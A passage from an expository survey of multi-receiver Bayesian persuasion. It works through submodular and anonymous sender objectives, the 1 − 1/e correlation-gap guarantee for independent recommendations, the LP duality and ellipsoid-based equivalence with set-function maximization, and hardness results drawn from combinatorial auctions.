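For a developer with three owners, equal shares of 1/3 pass the test because no smaller group is worth anything. For a lobbyist with a committee of three, no shares pass. Every pair is a majority worth 1, so each pair's shares would have to add up to at least 1. The three shares would then total at least 1.5, but the whole committee is worth only 1.

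When levels differ, public messages can do worse than private ones even if the objective is additive. In the three-receiver example, the shop sells 1.8 units on average with private messages but at most 1.4 with public ones. The best public scheme always recommends the product to everyone in the good state and does so with probability 0.2, the level of the most skeptical customer, in the bad state.

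Independent recommendations are optimal even less often. If all the levels lie strictly between 0 and 1, independent draws give every set of receivers positive probability. For any two sets $S$ and $T$, the sender could then move a little probability from $S$ and $T$ to their union and intersection, or the other way around, without changing how often any receiver hears "adopt". One of these moves would raise the expected value of her objective $f$ unless $f(S)+f(T)=f(S\cup T)+f(S\cap T)$. Independent draws can therefore be optimal only if this equation holds for all $S$ and $T$, which means that $f$ is additive. If $f$ is additive, they are always optimal, because correlation between the recommendations doesn't change the expected value of $f$.

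## 2016: submodular objectives and the 1 − 1/e limit

The spread-out scheme controls how many receivers adopt but not which ones, and a sender whose submodular objective is not anonymous cares about both.

Suppose the marketer wants to win over four opinion leaders, each with a persuasion level of 1/3, who have four followers between them. The first follower listens to leaders 1 and 2, the second to 2 and 3, the third to 3 and 4, and the fourth to 4 and 1. The marketer's utility is the number of followers who have at least one adopting leader, which is submodular. If she lays the leaders' segments end to end in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the marks give {1,4}, {2} and {3} with probability 1/3 each. In the bad state, she then reaches 2.33 followers on average. The order 1, 2, 4, 3 gives {1,3}, {2} and {4}, and she reaches 2.67. The number of adopters has the same distribution in both cases, but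 the second order is better because leaders 1 and 3 have no followers in common. It is also the best possible, since each follower has two leaders and so hears from an adopting one with probability at most 2/3.

With four leaders the right order is easy to spot. In a large network where every leader has a level of 1/k, the marketer reaches the corresponding bound only if leaders who share a follower never adopt together and every leader still adopts as often as his level allows. Deciding whether some scheme does both is a version of the graph-coloring problem and is NP-hard. A quickly computable closed formula for the optimum would answer that question, so no such formula exists unless P = NP. Babichenko and Barman prove a stronger theorem, which rules out even close approximations. They also give an algorithm that does as well as the theorem allows, guaranteeing a fraction 1 − 1/e − ε of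 the optimum, where 1 − 1/e is about 0.632 and ε is as small as one likes.

### Assigning receivers to slots

The algorithm needs only a value oracle for the sender's objective $f$, with $f(\emptyset)=0$. It approximates the concave closure $f^+(a)$, the sender's best payoff in the bad state.

It first sets aside every receiver whose level is below $1/n^2$. There may be many of them, but their levels add up to less than $1/n$. Suppose the sender has a good scheme for the other receivers. She uses it with probability $1-1/n$, and in the remaining time she recommends adoption to each of the hard-to-persuade receivers alone, with probability $a_i$. To see that this loses little, note that a submodular $f(S)$ is at most the value of the easier members of $S$ plus the sum of $f(\{i\})$ over the others. The optimum is therefore at most the best value from the easier receivers plus the sum of $a_i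 f(\{i\})$ over the rest. The combined scheme gets the second part in full and a fraction $1-1/n$ of the first. (In the preprint, Lemma 4.2 has this inequality the wrong way round, but the proof below it derives the correct direction.)

The next step rounds the probabilities for the remaining receivers down to multiples of $\delta = 1/(n^4(n+1))$. Some optimal scheme uses at most $n+1$ sets, so rounding costs at most $(n+1)\,\delta f(N)= f(N)/n^4$, where $N$ now stands for the remaining receivers. Since $f$ is submodular and every remaining level is at least $1/n^2$,

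$$\frac{f(N)}{n^4}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n^4}\sum_i f(\{i\})\;\le\;\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i a_i f(\{i\}).$$

The sender could recommend adoption to receiver $i$ alone with probability $a_i/n$, for each $i$, so the optimum is at least $\frac1n\sum_i a_i f(\{i\})$. Rounding therefore loses at most a fraction $1/n$ of the optimum. The second inequality above would fail if some receivers had tiny levels, so the algorithm removes those receivers first.

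After rounding, the sender can treat the bad state as $k=n^4(n+1)$ equally likely slots. She assigns receivers to slots, placing receiver $i$ in at most $a_i k$ of them. When the state is bad, she draws a slot at random and recommends adoption to the receivers in it. For the three receivers with levels 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, there are 324 slots, and the receivers can occupy at most 194, 129 and 64 of them, respectively. For 30 receivers there are about 25 million slots, so the algorithm is hardly practical as written, although it runs in polynomial time.

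Optimization theorists had already studied this assignment problem. A *matroid* is a rule, modeled on linear independence among vectors, for which subsets of a collection one may pick. A *partition matroid* sorts the items into bins and limits how many one may pick from each. Here the items are pairs of a receiver and a slot, and each receiver has his own bin. The average of $f$ over the slots is a monotone submodular function of the chosen pairs, because adding a receiver to one slot changes nothing in the others. Calinescu, Chekuri, Pál and Vondrák had shown in 2011 how to maximize such a function under any matroid constraint to within a factor of 1 − 1/e.

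Their method first allows a receiver to be partly in a slot. Each pair gets a number between 0 and 1, and the value of these numbers is the expected value of $f$ when every pair is drawn independently with its number as the probability. All the numbers start at 0 and rise over one unit of time. At each moment, the algorithm estimates by sampling how much each pair would add, and for each receiver it raises the numbers for his most valuable slots, as many as his limit allows, at rate 1. Let $g(t)$ be the value at time $t$ and OPT the value of the best assignment. By submodularity, the gains from the individual pairs in the best assignment add up to at least $\text{OPT}-g(t)$. The algorithm picks pairs that gain at least as much in total, so

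$$g'(t)\;\ge\;\text{OPT}-g(t),\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad g(1)\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\text{OPT}.$$

A second stage, *pipage rounding*, turns the fractions into whole assignments without losing value. *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search* (Filmus and Ward, 2012) later gave a simpler algorithm that reaches the same ratio without rounding. It starts with a greedy solution and improves it by local changes, using a related function instead of the real objective to judge each change.

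The slots already form a persuasive scheme. Babichenko and Barman solve a linear program over the $k$ sets found to get a scheme that uses at most $n+1$ of them. The whole procedure achieves at least $(1-\frac1n)(1-\frac2n)^2(1-\frac1e)$ of the optimum. This is only 0.53 for 30 receivers, but a finer grid and a lower cutoff bring it as close to $1-\frac1e \approx 0.632$ as desired.

### Independent recommendations

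Dughmi and Xu found a much simpler scheme with a slightly better guarantee. In the bad state, the sender tells each receiver to adopt with probability equal to his persuasion level, drawing the recommendations independently. The expected payoff in the bad state is then

$$F(a)=\sum_{S} f(S)\prod_{i\in S}a_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-a_i).$$

The scheme does not use the sender's objective $f$, so she needs no oracle for it and does not have to know it. As long as $f$ is monotone and submodular, she gets at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of the optimum, with no additional ε loss.

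Their proof has two parts. First, the best independent scheme gets at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum for any number of states. Second, with two states, the scheme above is the best independent one for every monotone objective, because raising any receiver's probability of hearing "adopt" never hurts the sender, and she can raise all of these probabilities to their limits at once. With more states, the best way to divide each receiver's tolerance among the bad states depends on the objective.

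The first part rests on the *correlation gap*, the largest possible ratio between $f^+(a)$ and $F(a)$ for a given objective. *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) introduced the term for a different problem, in which a planner knows how likely each customer is to need a service but not how the customers' needs are correlated, and wants to prepare for the worst joint distribution. Finding that distribution means solving the sender's linear program with the planner's cost in place of the sender's utility. The paper proves that the ratio is at most $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, for every monotone submodular function. According to *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016), Calinescu and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2007.

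A short proof starts with an upper bound on $f^+(a)$. For any sets $S$ and $T$, monotonicity and submodularity give

$$f(T)\;\le\; f(S\cup T)\;\le\; f(S)+\sum_{i\in T}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

Now hold $S$ fixed and average over the sets $T$ that an optimal scheme uses in the bad state. Receiver $i$ belongs to $T$ with probability at most $a_i$, so

$$f^+(a)\;\le\; f(S)+\sum_{i} a_i\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]\qquad\text{for every set } S.$$

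We can also build a random group over one hour by giving each receiver an alarm that rings at random moments, independently of the others, at an average rate of $a_i$ per hour. Each receiver joins the group when his alarm first rings. If the group is $S$, its expected value rises at the rate $\sum_i a_i[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)]$, which is at least $f^+(a)-f(S)$ by the bound above. The group's expected value $g(t)$ at time $t$ therefore satisfies $g'(t)\ge f^+(a)-g(t)$. This is the same inequality as before, so $g(1)\ge(1-1/e)f^+(a)$.

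After an hour, receiver $i$ is in the group with probability $1-e^{-a_i}$, independently of the others. The sender's scheme also recommends adoption to each receiver independently, with probability $a_i\ge 1-e^{-a_i}$. Since $f$ is monotone, $F(a)\ge g(1)\ge(1-1/e)f^+(a)$.

Over both states, the sender loses less than this suggests, because everyone adopts in the good state under either scheme. Since $f(N)$ is at least $f^+(a)$, where $N$ is again the set of all receivers, the scheme gets at least $1-(1-\gamma)/e$ of the optimum, where $\gamma$ is the prior probability of the good state. In the three-receiver example, $\gamma$ is 1/3 and this bound is 75 percent.

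### What independence can cost

With independent recommendations, the founder in that example finds an investor with probability 0.808 in the bad state and 0.872 over both states, while the best scheme guarantees one. Independent recommendations work about as well for the marketer with four leaders. In the bad state, each follower hears from at least one leader with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, so the marketer reaches 2.22 followers on average, 83 percent of the best possible 2.67.

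The loss from independent recommendations can be larger when there are many hard-to-persuade receivers. Suppose the founder faces $n$ investors, each with a level of $1/n$. If she picks one investor at random and recommends adoption only to him, she always succeeds. If she draws each recommendation independently, she fails when every draw is "decline", so she succeeds with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$.

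| Investors | Best private scheme | Independent recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.634 |
| Limit for large $n$ | 1 | 0.632 |

Agrawal and colleagues use this example to show that no constant better than theirs is possible for independent recommendations, even though the objective here is anonymous and the spread-out scheme solves the problem exactly.

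Independent recommendations are a reasonable starting point for the slot method, because drawing them is the same as spreading each receiver evenly over all the slots. The sender can then concentrate each receiver in particular slots by moving that receiver's probability between slots in whichever direction raises the average value. Even a greedy rule, which adds the most valuable receiver-slot pair at each step, is optimal for the founder with three investors. It fills empty slots first, and the investors have 387 places in total for 324 slots, so no slot stays empty. For submodular objectives in general, this greedy rule guarantees only half the optimum.

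A sender could also use pairwise independent recommendations, where any two receivers' messages are independent but those of larger groups may be correlated. In the three-receiver example, the best such scheme raises the founder's chance in the bad state from 0.808 to 0.84. Researchers had conjectured that the best pairwise independent scheme always gets at least 3/4 of the optimum. This was already known for two and three receivers, and Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, proves it for four with an AI-assisted argument that ends in a computer check of 2,745 systems of linear conditions. In an AI-assisted counterexample with five receivers, the best pairwise independent scheme gets only 479/640 of the optimum, just under 0.75. Ramachandra also shows that the worst case falls to 1 − 1/e as the number of receivers grows. Pairwise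 independence guarantees 3/4 of the optimum for a founder who needs one investor, but for submodular objectives in general it guarantees no better constant than full independence does.

The guarantee depends on both assumptions about $f$. If the objective is supermodular, independent recommendations can be exponentially worse than nested ones. A developer who needs all $n$ owners to sell, each with a level of 1/2, succeeds in the bad state with probability 1/2 if she nests her recommendations and $2^{-n}$ if she draws them independently.

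The 1 − 1/e guarantee can also fail when the objective is not monotone. Suppose the sender wants receiver 1 to adopt and receiver 2 to decline, and their levels are ε and 1 − ε. Independent recommendations at these levels succeed in the bad state with probability ε², but she could reach ε by never recommending adoption to receiver 2. For submodular functions that need not be monotone, *On Submodular Prophet Inequalities and Correlation Gap* (2021) shows that $F(a)$ is at least $(1-p)(1-1/e)f^+(a)$ if no level exceeds $p$.

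### Why no fast algorithm does better

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than the simple scheme does. Babichenko and Barman prove this by adapting a theorem about auctions.

In a *combinatorial auction*, an auctioneer divides goods among players to maximize *welfare*, the sum of the players' utilities. Suppose $K$ players all have the same submodular utility function $f$. Let each good correspond to a receiver with persuasion level $1/K$. Any division of the goods then gives the sender a scheme for the bad state. She picks a player at random and recommends adoption to the receivers who correspond to that player's goods. Each receiver hears "adopt" with probability $1/K$, and the sender's payoff is the players' average utility. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, the independent scheme corresponds to giving each good to a random player, so this random division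 achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best welfare.

In 2005, Khot, Lipton and colleagues proved in *Inapproximability Results for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Utility Functions* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best welfare. A graph is 3-colorable if its vertices can be colored with three colors so that neighbors differ. It is NP-hard to distinguish 3-colorable graphs from graphs in which every coloring with three colors gives the same color to both ends of at least some fixed fraction of the edges. The proof turns a given graph into an auction in which each good is a set of points and a player's utility is the number of points his goods cover. If the graph is 3-colorable, some division of the goods lets every player cover all the points. If it is of the second kind, the players cover on average at most slightly more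 than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the points under every division. An algorithm that guaranteed a better fraction could therefore distinguish the two kinds of graph.

The fraction comes from how the goods overlap. In the simplified version, which is proved in full, the points fall into blocks, and each block can be cut in half in many ways. Two halves from the same cut cover the whole block, but two halves from different cuts overlap like independent random halves and cover only 3/4 of it. A player can get matching halves throughout only if his goods come from a consistent coloring of the graph. The full theorem cuts each block into $h$ parts instead of two, so $h$ mismatched parts cover about $1-(1-1/h)^h$ of a block, the same expression as the founder's chance with $h$ independent investors.

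This does not carry over to persuasion automatically, because each good in the auction goes to exactly one player, while the sender can use any probability distribution over sets of receivers that respects the levels. Agrawal and colleagues give an example with identical submodular utilities in which the best division achieves only 11/12 of what a distribution can. So the sender might do well even on a graph that is far from 3-colorable. Babichenko and Barman rule this out by reworking the proof. They replace the count of players whose goods cover a block with the probability that the sender's random set covers it. The averaging steps still work, with Jensen's inequality in place of the original convexity argument, so the limit of 1 − 1/e applies to every scheme.

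Their preprint states the threshold as 1 − 1/e − ε, but the minus sign must be a slip. That threshold would contradict their algorithm unless P = NP, and the theorem they rely on has 1 − 1/e + ε.

The result does not depend on how the algorithm accesses $f$, because the $f$ in the construction has a short explicit description, a list of sets of points, which an algorithm could read in full. For the corresponding auctions, Mirrokni, Schapira and Vondrák (2007) prove lower bounds on the number of value queries, and these bounds hold even if P = NP.

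Khot and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover algorithms that use demand queries. Dughmi and Xu showed that a sender with a demand oracle can compute her exact optimum. The auctioneer cannot do the same, because she has to settle on a single division of the goods. *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2012) proves that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/(2e), about 0.816, of the best welfare requires exponential communication between the auctioneer and the players, so a polynomial number of demand queries is not enough.

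### Better ratios for narrower classes

The hardness theorem concerns the whole class of monotone submodular objectives, so better ratios are possible on parts of it, such as the objectives in which no receiver ever becomes redundant. Suppose that each adopter adds at least a fraction $1-c$ of what he would be worth alone, however many others adopt, where $c$ is the *curvature* of the objective. Then $f$ is the sum of an additive function worth $(1-c)f(\{i\})$ per adopter and a remainder that is still monotone and submodular. Independent recommendations lose nothing on the additive part and at most a fraction $1/e$ on the remainder. The remainder accounts for at most a fraction $c$ of $f^+(a)$, so the scheme gets at least $1-c/e$ of the optimum. If each adopter adds at least half of his stand-alone value, this bound is about 82 percent.

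The marketer's problem also gets easier if followers respond to hearing from several leaders. Suppose a follower is worth 1 to her for each of his leaders who adopts, up to a maximum of $\ell$. The case $\ell=1$ is the earlier one, and there 1 − 1/e is the best possible ratio. For larger $\ell$, independent recommendations guarantee a fraction

$$1-\frac{\ell^{\ell}e^{-\ell}}{\ell!},$$

which is 0.729 for $\ell=2$, 0.776 for $\ell=3$ and 0.875 for $\ell=10$. The bound holds for each follower separately. It therefore holds for their sum, because $F$ of a sum is the sum of the $F$s, while $f^+$ of a sum is at most the sum of the $f^+$s.

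Husić, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Correlation Gap of Matroids*, show that ratios others had found for several such problems, including some in coding theory and approval voting, are correlation gaps. They also extend the bounds to the *rank function* of any matroid, which gives the size of the largest permitted subset of a set. A sender has this kind of objective if only certain combinations of adopters are usable, as when a firm can serve at most two customers in each region and ten overall. The guarantee exceeds 1 − 1/e whenever every pair of adopters is usable, and it increases as the smallest unusable combination gets larger. Giving the adopters different weights never makes the worst case worse.

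When the sender's objective is a single rank function, she can compute the exact optimum, because a greedy algorithm answers demand queries for these functions. The correlation gap then measures only what she loses by drawing recommendations independently. The problem becomes hard when the objective is a sum of several rank functions. The marketer's objective with $\ell=1$ is a sum of the simplest rank functions, with one for each follower that equals 1 if any of his leaders adopts. The hardness proof uses objectives of exactly this form.

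## 2016–2017: many states, and the equivalence with maximizing a set function

With more than two states, the sender has to decide how to correlate her recommendations and in which bad states to use up each receiver's tolerance.

Suppose the product in the three-receiver example can be good, mediocre or bad, with probability 1/3 each. As before, the receivers gain 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 from adopting a good product and lose 1 from a bad one. Each loses 0.5 from a mediocre one. The sender always recommends a good product to everyone. If she recommends a mediocre one to receiver 1 with probability $x$ and a bad one with probability $y$, he complies as long as $0.5x+y\le1.2$. The limits for the other two receivers are 0.8 and 0.4.

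A shop that earns 1 on each sale does best by using up each receiver's tolerance in the mediocre state first, because adopting a mediocre product hurts a receiver half as much as adopting a bad one. Receivers 1 and 2 then always adopt a mediocre product, and they adopt a bad one with probability 0.7 and 0.3. Receiver 3 adopts a mediocre product with probability 0.8 and never adopts a bad one. With this method, a lobbyist who needs two of the three to adopt would win 30 percent of the time in the bad state and 77 percent overall. She does better if she does not recommend adoption to receiver 3 in the mediocre state, where the other two already form a majority, and saves his tolerance for the bad state. There she recommends adoption to {1,2} with probability 0.3 and to {1,3} with probability 0.4, which raises her overall success rate to 90 percent.

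### Prices on the receivers' trust

Dughmi and Xu handle both decisions at once with the linear program for the sender's problem. Here $\lambda(\theta)$ is the prior probability of state $\theta$, and $u_i(\theta)$ is what receiver $i$ gains by adopting. The program has one persuasiveness constraint per receiver and one constraint per state that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first and one constraint for each of its variables. The two programs have the same optimal value. Here the dual has a variable $\alpha_i$ for each receiver and a variable $y_\theta$ for each state:

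$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & \sum_\theta y_\theta\\
\text{subject to}\quad & y_\theta\;\ge\;\lambda(\theta)\Big[f_\theta(S)+\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i u_i(\theta)\Big]\quad\text{for every state }\theta\text{ and set } S,\\
& \alpha_i\ge 0\quad\text{for every receiver } i .
\end{aligned}
$$

One can read $\alpha_i$ as the weight the sender puts on receiver $i$'s payoff. Whenever she tells him to adopt, add $\alpha_i$ times his gain from adopting to her payoff, or subtract $\alpha_i$ times his loss. Under a persuasive scheme, each receiver's expected gains from following her recommendations to adopt at least cover his expected losses, so this adjustment cannot lower her expected payoff. If she ignores persuasiveness and picks the set of adopters that maximizes her adjusted payoff in each state, the resulting expected value is therefore an upper bound on her payoff from every persuasive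 scheme. The dual program chooses the weights that minimize this bound, and at those weights the bound equals the optimum.

Setting a price of 1/2 for every receiver proves that the lobbyist cannot do better than 90 percent. In the good state, she gets 1 for the majority plus 1/2 × (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 1.2 from the prices, a total of 2.2. In the mediocre state, she gets 1 for the majority, and subtracting 0.5 for a pair of receivers leaves 0.5. In the bad state, subtracting 1 for a pair leaves 0. The average over the three states is 2.7/3 = 0.9, which equals her success rate.

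### Solving a program with billions of constraints

With 30 receivers and three states, the dual has 33 variables and more than three billion constraints. The *ellipsoid method* can solve such a program without listing the constraints. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain a solution, and tests whether the center satisfies every constraint. If some constraint fails, the solutions all lie on one side of a plane through the center, so the method discards the other half and draws a smaller ellipsoid around what remains. To find the minimum, it adds a cap on the total $\sum_\theta y_\theta$ and repeats the search with different caps. The number of steps grows only polynomially in the number of variables and the number of digits in the input.

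The method needs a subroutine that takes proposed values for the variables and returns a violated constraint if there is one. In the dual, the prices turn into weights $w_i=\alpha_iu_i(\theta)$, and the subroutine has to find, for each state, the set that maximizes

$$f_\theta(S)+\sum_{i\in S}w_i .$$

If $\lambda(\theta)$ times this maximum exceeds $y_\theta$, the maximizing set gives a violated constraint. If this does not happen in any state, all the constraints hold. An algorithm that can maximize the sender's objective plus any additive function can therefore check billions of constraints with one maximization per state.

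The sender can find the scheme by solving her own program with only the sets that the subroutine returned. There are only polynomially many of them, and their constraints alone determine the dual's optimum. The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so a programmer would more likely use *column generation*. This method starts with a few sets, solves the small program, uses the same subroutine to find the best set at the resulting dual values, adds that set, and repeats.

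### The equivalence theorem

Dughmi and Xu prove that the connection also holds in the other direction. For any class of monotone objectives, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best private scheme for every instance with objectives from the class if and only if a polynomial-time algorithm can maximize $f(S)+\sum_{i\in S}w_i$ for every $f$ in the class and all weights, positive or negative.

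For the converse, suppose we have a fast algorithm for persuasion and want to maximize $f(S)$ minus the prices $p_i$ of the members of $S$. Consider all combinations of prices and a number $v$ that satisfy

$$v+\sum_{i\in S}p_i\;\ge\; f(S)\quad\text{for every set } S .$$

For given prices, the smallest such $v$ is the maximum we want. If $v$ is slightly smaller, only the constraints of the maximizing sets fail. So, given a subroutine that finds violated constraints, we could find the best set by trying different values of $v$.

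The ellipsoid method can supply this subroutine because it also works in reverse. An algorithm that minimizes every linear function over a region can be used to find a constraint that a given point violates. Dughmi and Xu show that only linear functions of the form $\sum_i a_ip_i+v$, with every $a_i$ between 0 and 1, matter here, because the minimum of any other is either trivial or unbounded. By duality, the minimum of $\sum_i a_ip_i+v$ over the region is the concave closure $f^+(a)$. The persuasion algorithm computes this value, because it is the sender's best payoff in the bad state of a two-state problem with persuasion levels $a_i$.

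The converse uses only two states, so adding more does not make the exact problem harder in principle. If a class of objectives has a fast exact algorithm for two states and arbitrary persuasion levels, it also has one for any number of states, as long as the input lists them all. Babichenko and Barman's algorithm for anonymous objectives therefore already implied a many-state version, although their paper covers only two states.

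### Objectives with exact algorithms

Adding weights to a supermodular objective leaves it supermodular, and a standard algorithm maximizes such functions in polynomial time using only a value oracle. For an anonymous objective, the best set of any size $k$ consists of the $k$ receivers with the highest weights, so it is enough to sort the receivers by weight once and compare $n+1$ candidate sets.

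Dughmi and Xu add that this direction of the theorem does not need monotonicity. Without it, the sender must also ensure that receivers follow the advice to decline. This adds a second weight per receiver, but the total is still a sum over receivers. The algorithm therefore also works for a restaurant owner who wants exactly 40 guests and loses money on each additional one.

Other objectives qualify because they have the *gross-substitutes* property. An objective has this property if, when the sender buys receivers at given prices and some prices rise, she still has a best choice that keeps all the receivers she had chosen whose prices stayed the same. An example is the utility of a festival organizer with several different jobs to fill. Each adopter can take at most one job, some suit a job better than others, and her utility is the value of the best assignment. For these objectives, a greedy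 algorithm finds the best set by repeatedly adding the receiver with the highest gain net of price until no gain is positive. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) explains that this algorithm answers every demand query correctly exactly when the objective has the gross-substitutes property. *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries* (2020) extends the simulation of a demand oracle by a value oracle to goods that come in several units.

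The marketer with four opinion leaders shows how the greedy algorithm can fail. Each leader has two followers, and leaders 1 and 3 have none in common. Suppose the leaders' prices are 1.2, 1.1, 1.2 and 3. The greedy algorithm picks leader 2 first, for a net gain of 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, and then stops, since leaders 1 and 3 would each add only one new follower at a price of 1.2. Choosing leaders 1 and 3 instead would have given a net gain of 4 − 2.4 = 1.6. The marketer's objective is submodular but lacks the gross-substitutes property. *When Are Welfare Guarantees Robust?* (2016) considers auctions where each bidder's values lie within a factor 1 + ε of values with this property, and concludes that the property's computational advantages do not carry over without further assumptions.

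With a demand oracle, the sender can find the exact optimum for any monotone objective. Feldman's definition allows only nonnegative prices, but the dual also produces negative prices, or credits. The sender sets these to zero, queries the oracle, and adds every receiver with a credit to the answer. Because $f$ is monotone, adding these receivers never lowers it, and the sender collects every credit.

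The converse also shows that some simple-looking objectives are hard. Suppose a takeover bidder needs the support of shareholders who together hold more than half of the shares. At given prices, her best set is either empty or the majority group with the lowest total price. Finding that group is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when the holdings can be arbitrarily large numbers. So finding her exact optimal scheme is NP-hard even with two states, although the same problem with one vote per person is easy. If the holdings are small whole numbers, the problem can be solved quickly with a table of the lowest total price for each number of shares.

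*Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) reuses the dual and the ellipsoid method for receivers who first report their preferences to the sender.

All of these algorithms take time polynomial in the number of states, which can be very large. A product with 40 features, each either present or absent, has about 1.1 trillion possible states. For such cases, Dughmi and Xu assume only that the sender can draw random states from the prior. After she observes the true state, she draws a sample of others and solves the linear program as if the sample and the true state were the only possible states, with the persuasiveness constraints slightly relaxed. She then sends the recommendation this gives for the true state. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a sample of polynomial size brings her within ε of the optimum, and no receiver loses more than ε by following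 her advice. Dughmi and Xu note that an algorithm with access only to samples cannot avoid either the sender's loss or the receivers', so it needs this kind of *bi-criteria* approximation.

### Submodular objectives with many states

The equivalence theorem concerns exact optima. Dughmi and Xu listed an approximate version as an open question in a 2018 talk. For submodular objectives, where the exact problem is NP-hard, they use a separate algorithm. If $f_\theta$ is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm gets at least $(1-1/e)\,\text{OPT}-\varepsilon$, where OPT is the sender's optimal payoff, in time polynomial in the number of receivers, the number of states and 1/ε.

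The main step shows that some scheme within ε of the optimum is simple: in each state, it picks one of

$$K=\frac{108\,n\log(2n|\Theta|)}{\varepsilon^3}$$

fixed sets of receivers (not necessarily distinct), all with equal probability. Here $|\Theta|$ is the number of states. The proof starts from an optimal scheme and modifies it in two ways. Wherever the scheme recommends adoption to a receiver with probability less than $\varepsilon/(3n)$, in a state that is bad for him, the sender now tells him to decline. This costs her at most ε/3. She then scales down all the remaining bad recommendations by a factor of $3/(3+\varepsilon)$, which costs at most another ε/3 and gives every persuasiveness constraint some slack. Finally she draws $K$ sets at random from the modified scheme in each state. The first change ensures that every remaining bad recommendation is frequent enough for $K$ draws to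 estimate its frequency well, and the second ensures that small estimation errors do not violate persuasiveness. With positive probability, the drawn sets respect all the constraints and lose at most another ε/3, so at least one suitable choice of sets must exist. The argument uses only monotonicity, so it holds for every monotone objective.

The algorithm then searches for good sets with the continuous greedy method from the two-state case. It represents the $K$ sets as slots and chooses a number between 0 and 1 for each receiver, state and slot. With two states, each receiver could fill a fixed number of slots. With more states, slots in different states use up a receiver's tolerance at different rates, so the constraint is a weighted budget across all the states. The sender picks a slot for the true state at random and recommends adoption to each receiver independently, with the probability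 that the slot assigns to him, so she does not need to round the fractions either. For 30 receivers, ten states and ε = 0.1, there are about 21 million slots per state.

A single slot per state is enough for the same guarantee. The proof that independent recommendations lose at most a fraction 1/e with two states carries over. That proof used the bound that, for every set $S$, $f^+(a)$ is at most $f(S)$ plus the sum of $a_i$ times what each receiver $i$ would add to $S$. In each state, let $a_i$ be the frequency with which the best scheme tells receiver $i$ to adopt. Averaging the bound over the random sets that the sender's current independent scheme draws shows that if she raises her probabilities in proportion to these frequencies, her payoff $G$ rises at a rate of at least OPT − $G$. Continuous greedy picks a direction at least this good at every moment, so it ends with at least (1 −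 1/e)OPT, apart from sampling error. The sender can therefore draw her recommendations independently in every state and keep this guarantee, provided she chooses the probabilities with her objective in mind.

### Schemes that ignore the objective

With two states, one independent scheme worked for every monotone submodular objective. Dughmi and Xu show that no such universal scheme works well with many states.

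Their construction has ten receivers and 101 equally likely states. In one state, every receiver gains 1 from adopting, and the sender does not care what they do. In the other 100, every receiver loses 1 from adopting. A receiver will comply if his probabilities of hearing "adopt" in these 100 bad states add up to at most 1. In ten of the bad states, the sender earns 1 if at least one receiver adopts, and in the other 90 she earns nothing. If she knows which ten these are, she can tell a different receiver to adopt in each, which gives her an expected payoff of 10/101.

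A scheme that ignores the objective has to be the same whichever ten states count. Its expected number of recommendations, summed over the 100 bad states, is at most ten. If the ten states that count are chosen at random, on average only a tenth of these recommendations fall in those states, so the average payoff is at most 1/101. For at least one choice of the ten states, the scheme therefore gets at most a tenth of the optimum. With $m$ bad states, the same construction limits the scheme to about $1/\sqrt m$ of the optimum. The proof needs an objective that varies by state, so it does not rule out a good universal scheme for senders whose objective is the same in every state.

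The best independent scheme is hard to find even when the objective is known. Dughmi and Xu turn any combinatorial auction with submodular bidders into a persuasion problem, with a receiver for each good, a bad state for each bidder, and one good state that the sender does not care about. The limit on a receiver's total probability of hearing "adopt" in the bad states then matches the rule that each good goes to only one bidder. It is therefore NP-hard to find an independent scheme that achieves more than 1 − 1/e of the best independent scheme's value. This means the guarantee from continuous greedy is the best possible here too.

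### Objectives known only through a value oracle

Supermodular, anonymous and submodular objectives have good algorithms that only look up values of $f$. For monotone objectives in general, a short argument proves that looking up values is not enough even for a rough approximation.

Divide $n$ receivers at random into $k$ secret parts of size $n/k$. Let $f(S)=1$ if $S$ contains a whole part or has at least $n/2$ members, and $0$ otherwise. This objective is monotone. Every receiver has a persuasion level of $1/k$. In the bad state, a sender who knows the parts can pick one at random and recommend adoption to its members. Each receiver then hears "adopt" with probability $1/k$, and the sender always earns 1.

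Now suppose she has only a value oracle. Queries about sets with at least $n/2$ members always return 1, so she learns nothing from them. A smaller set contains any given part with probability below $2^{-n/k}$, because each member of the part is in the set with probability below $1/2$, even given that the earlier members are. It therefore contains some part with probability below $k\,2^{-n/k}$. Until a query finds a part, every answer depends only on the size of the set, so earlier answers don't help her choose later queries, and the probability that any query finds a part is at most the sum of the bounds for each query. If $n/k$ is at least $(\log_2 n)^2$, the bound for one query is below $n\cdot n^{-\log_2 n}$, which shrinks faster than $n^{-c}$ for any constant $c$. Polynomially many queries will then almost never find a part.

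If she finds no part, whatever scheme she settles on has almost no chance of hitting one either, so she earns 1 only when at least $n/2$ receivers adopt. The expected number of adopters in the bad state is at most $n/k$, so this happens with probability at most

$$\frac{n/k}{n/2}=\frac2k .$$

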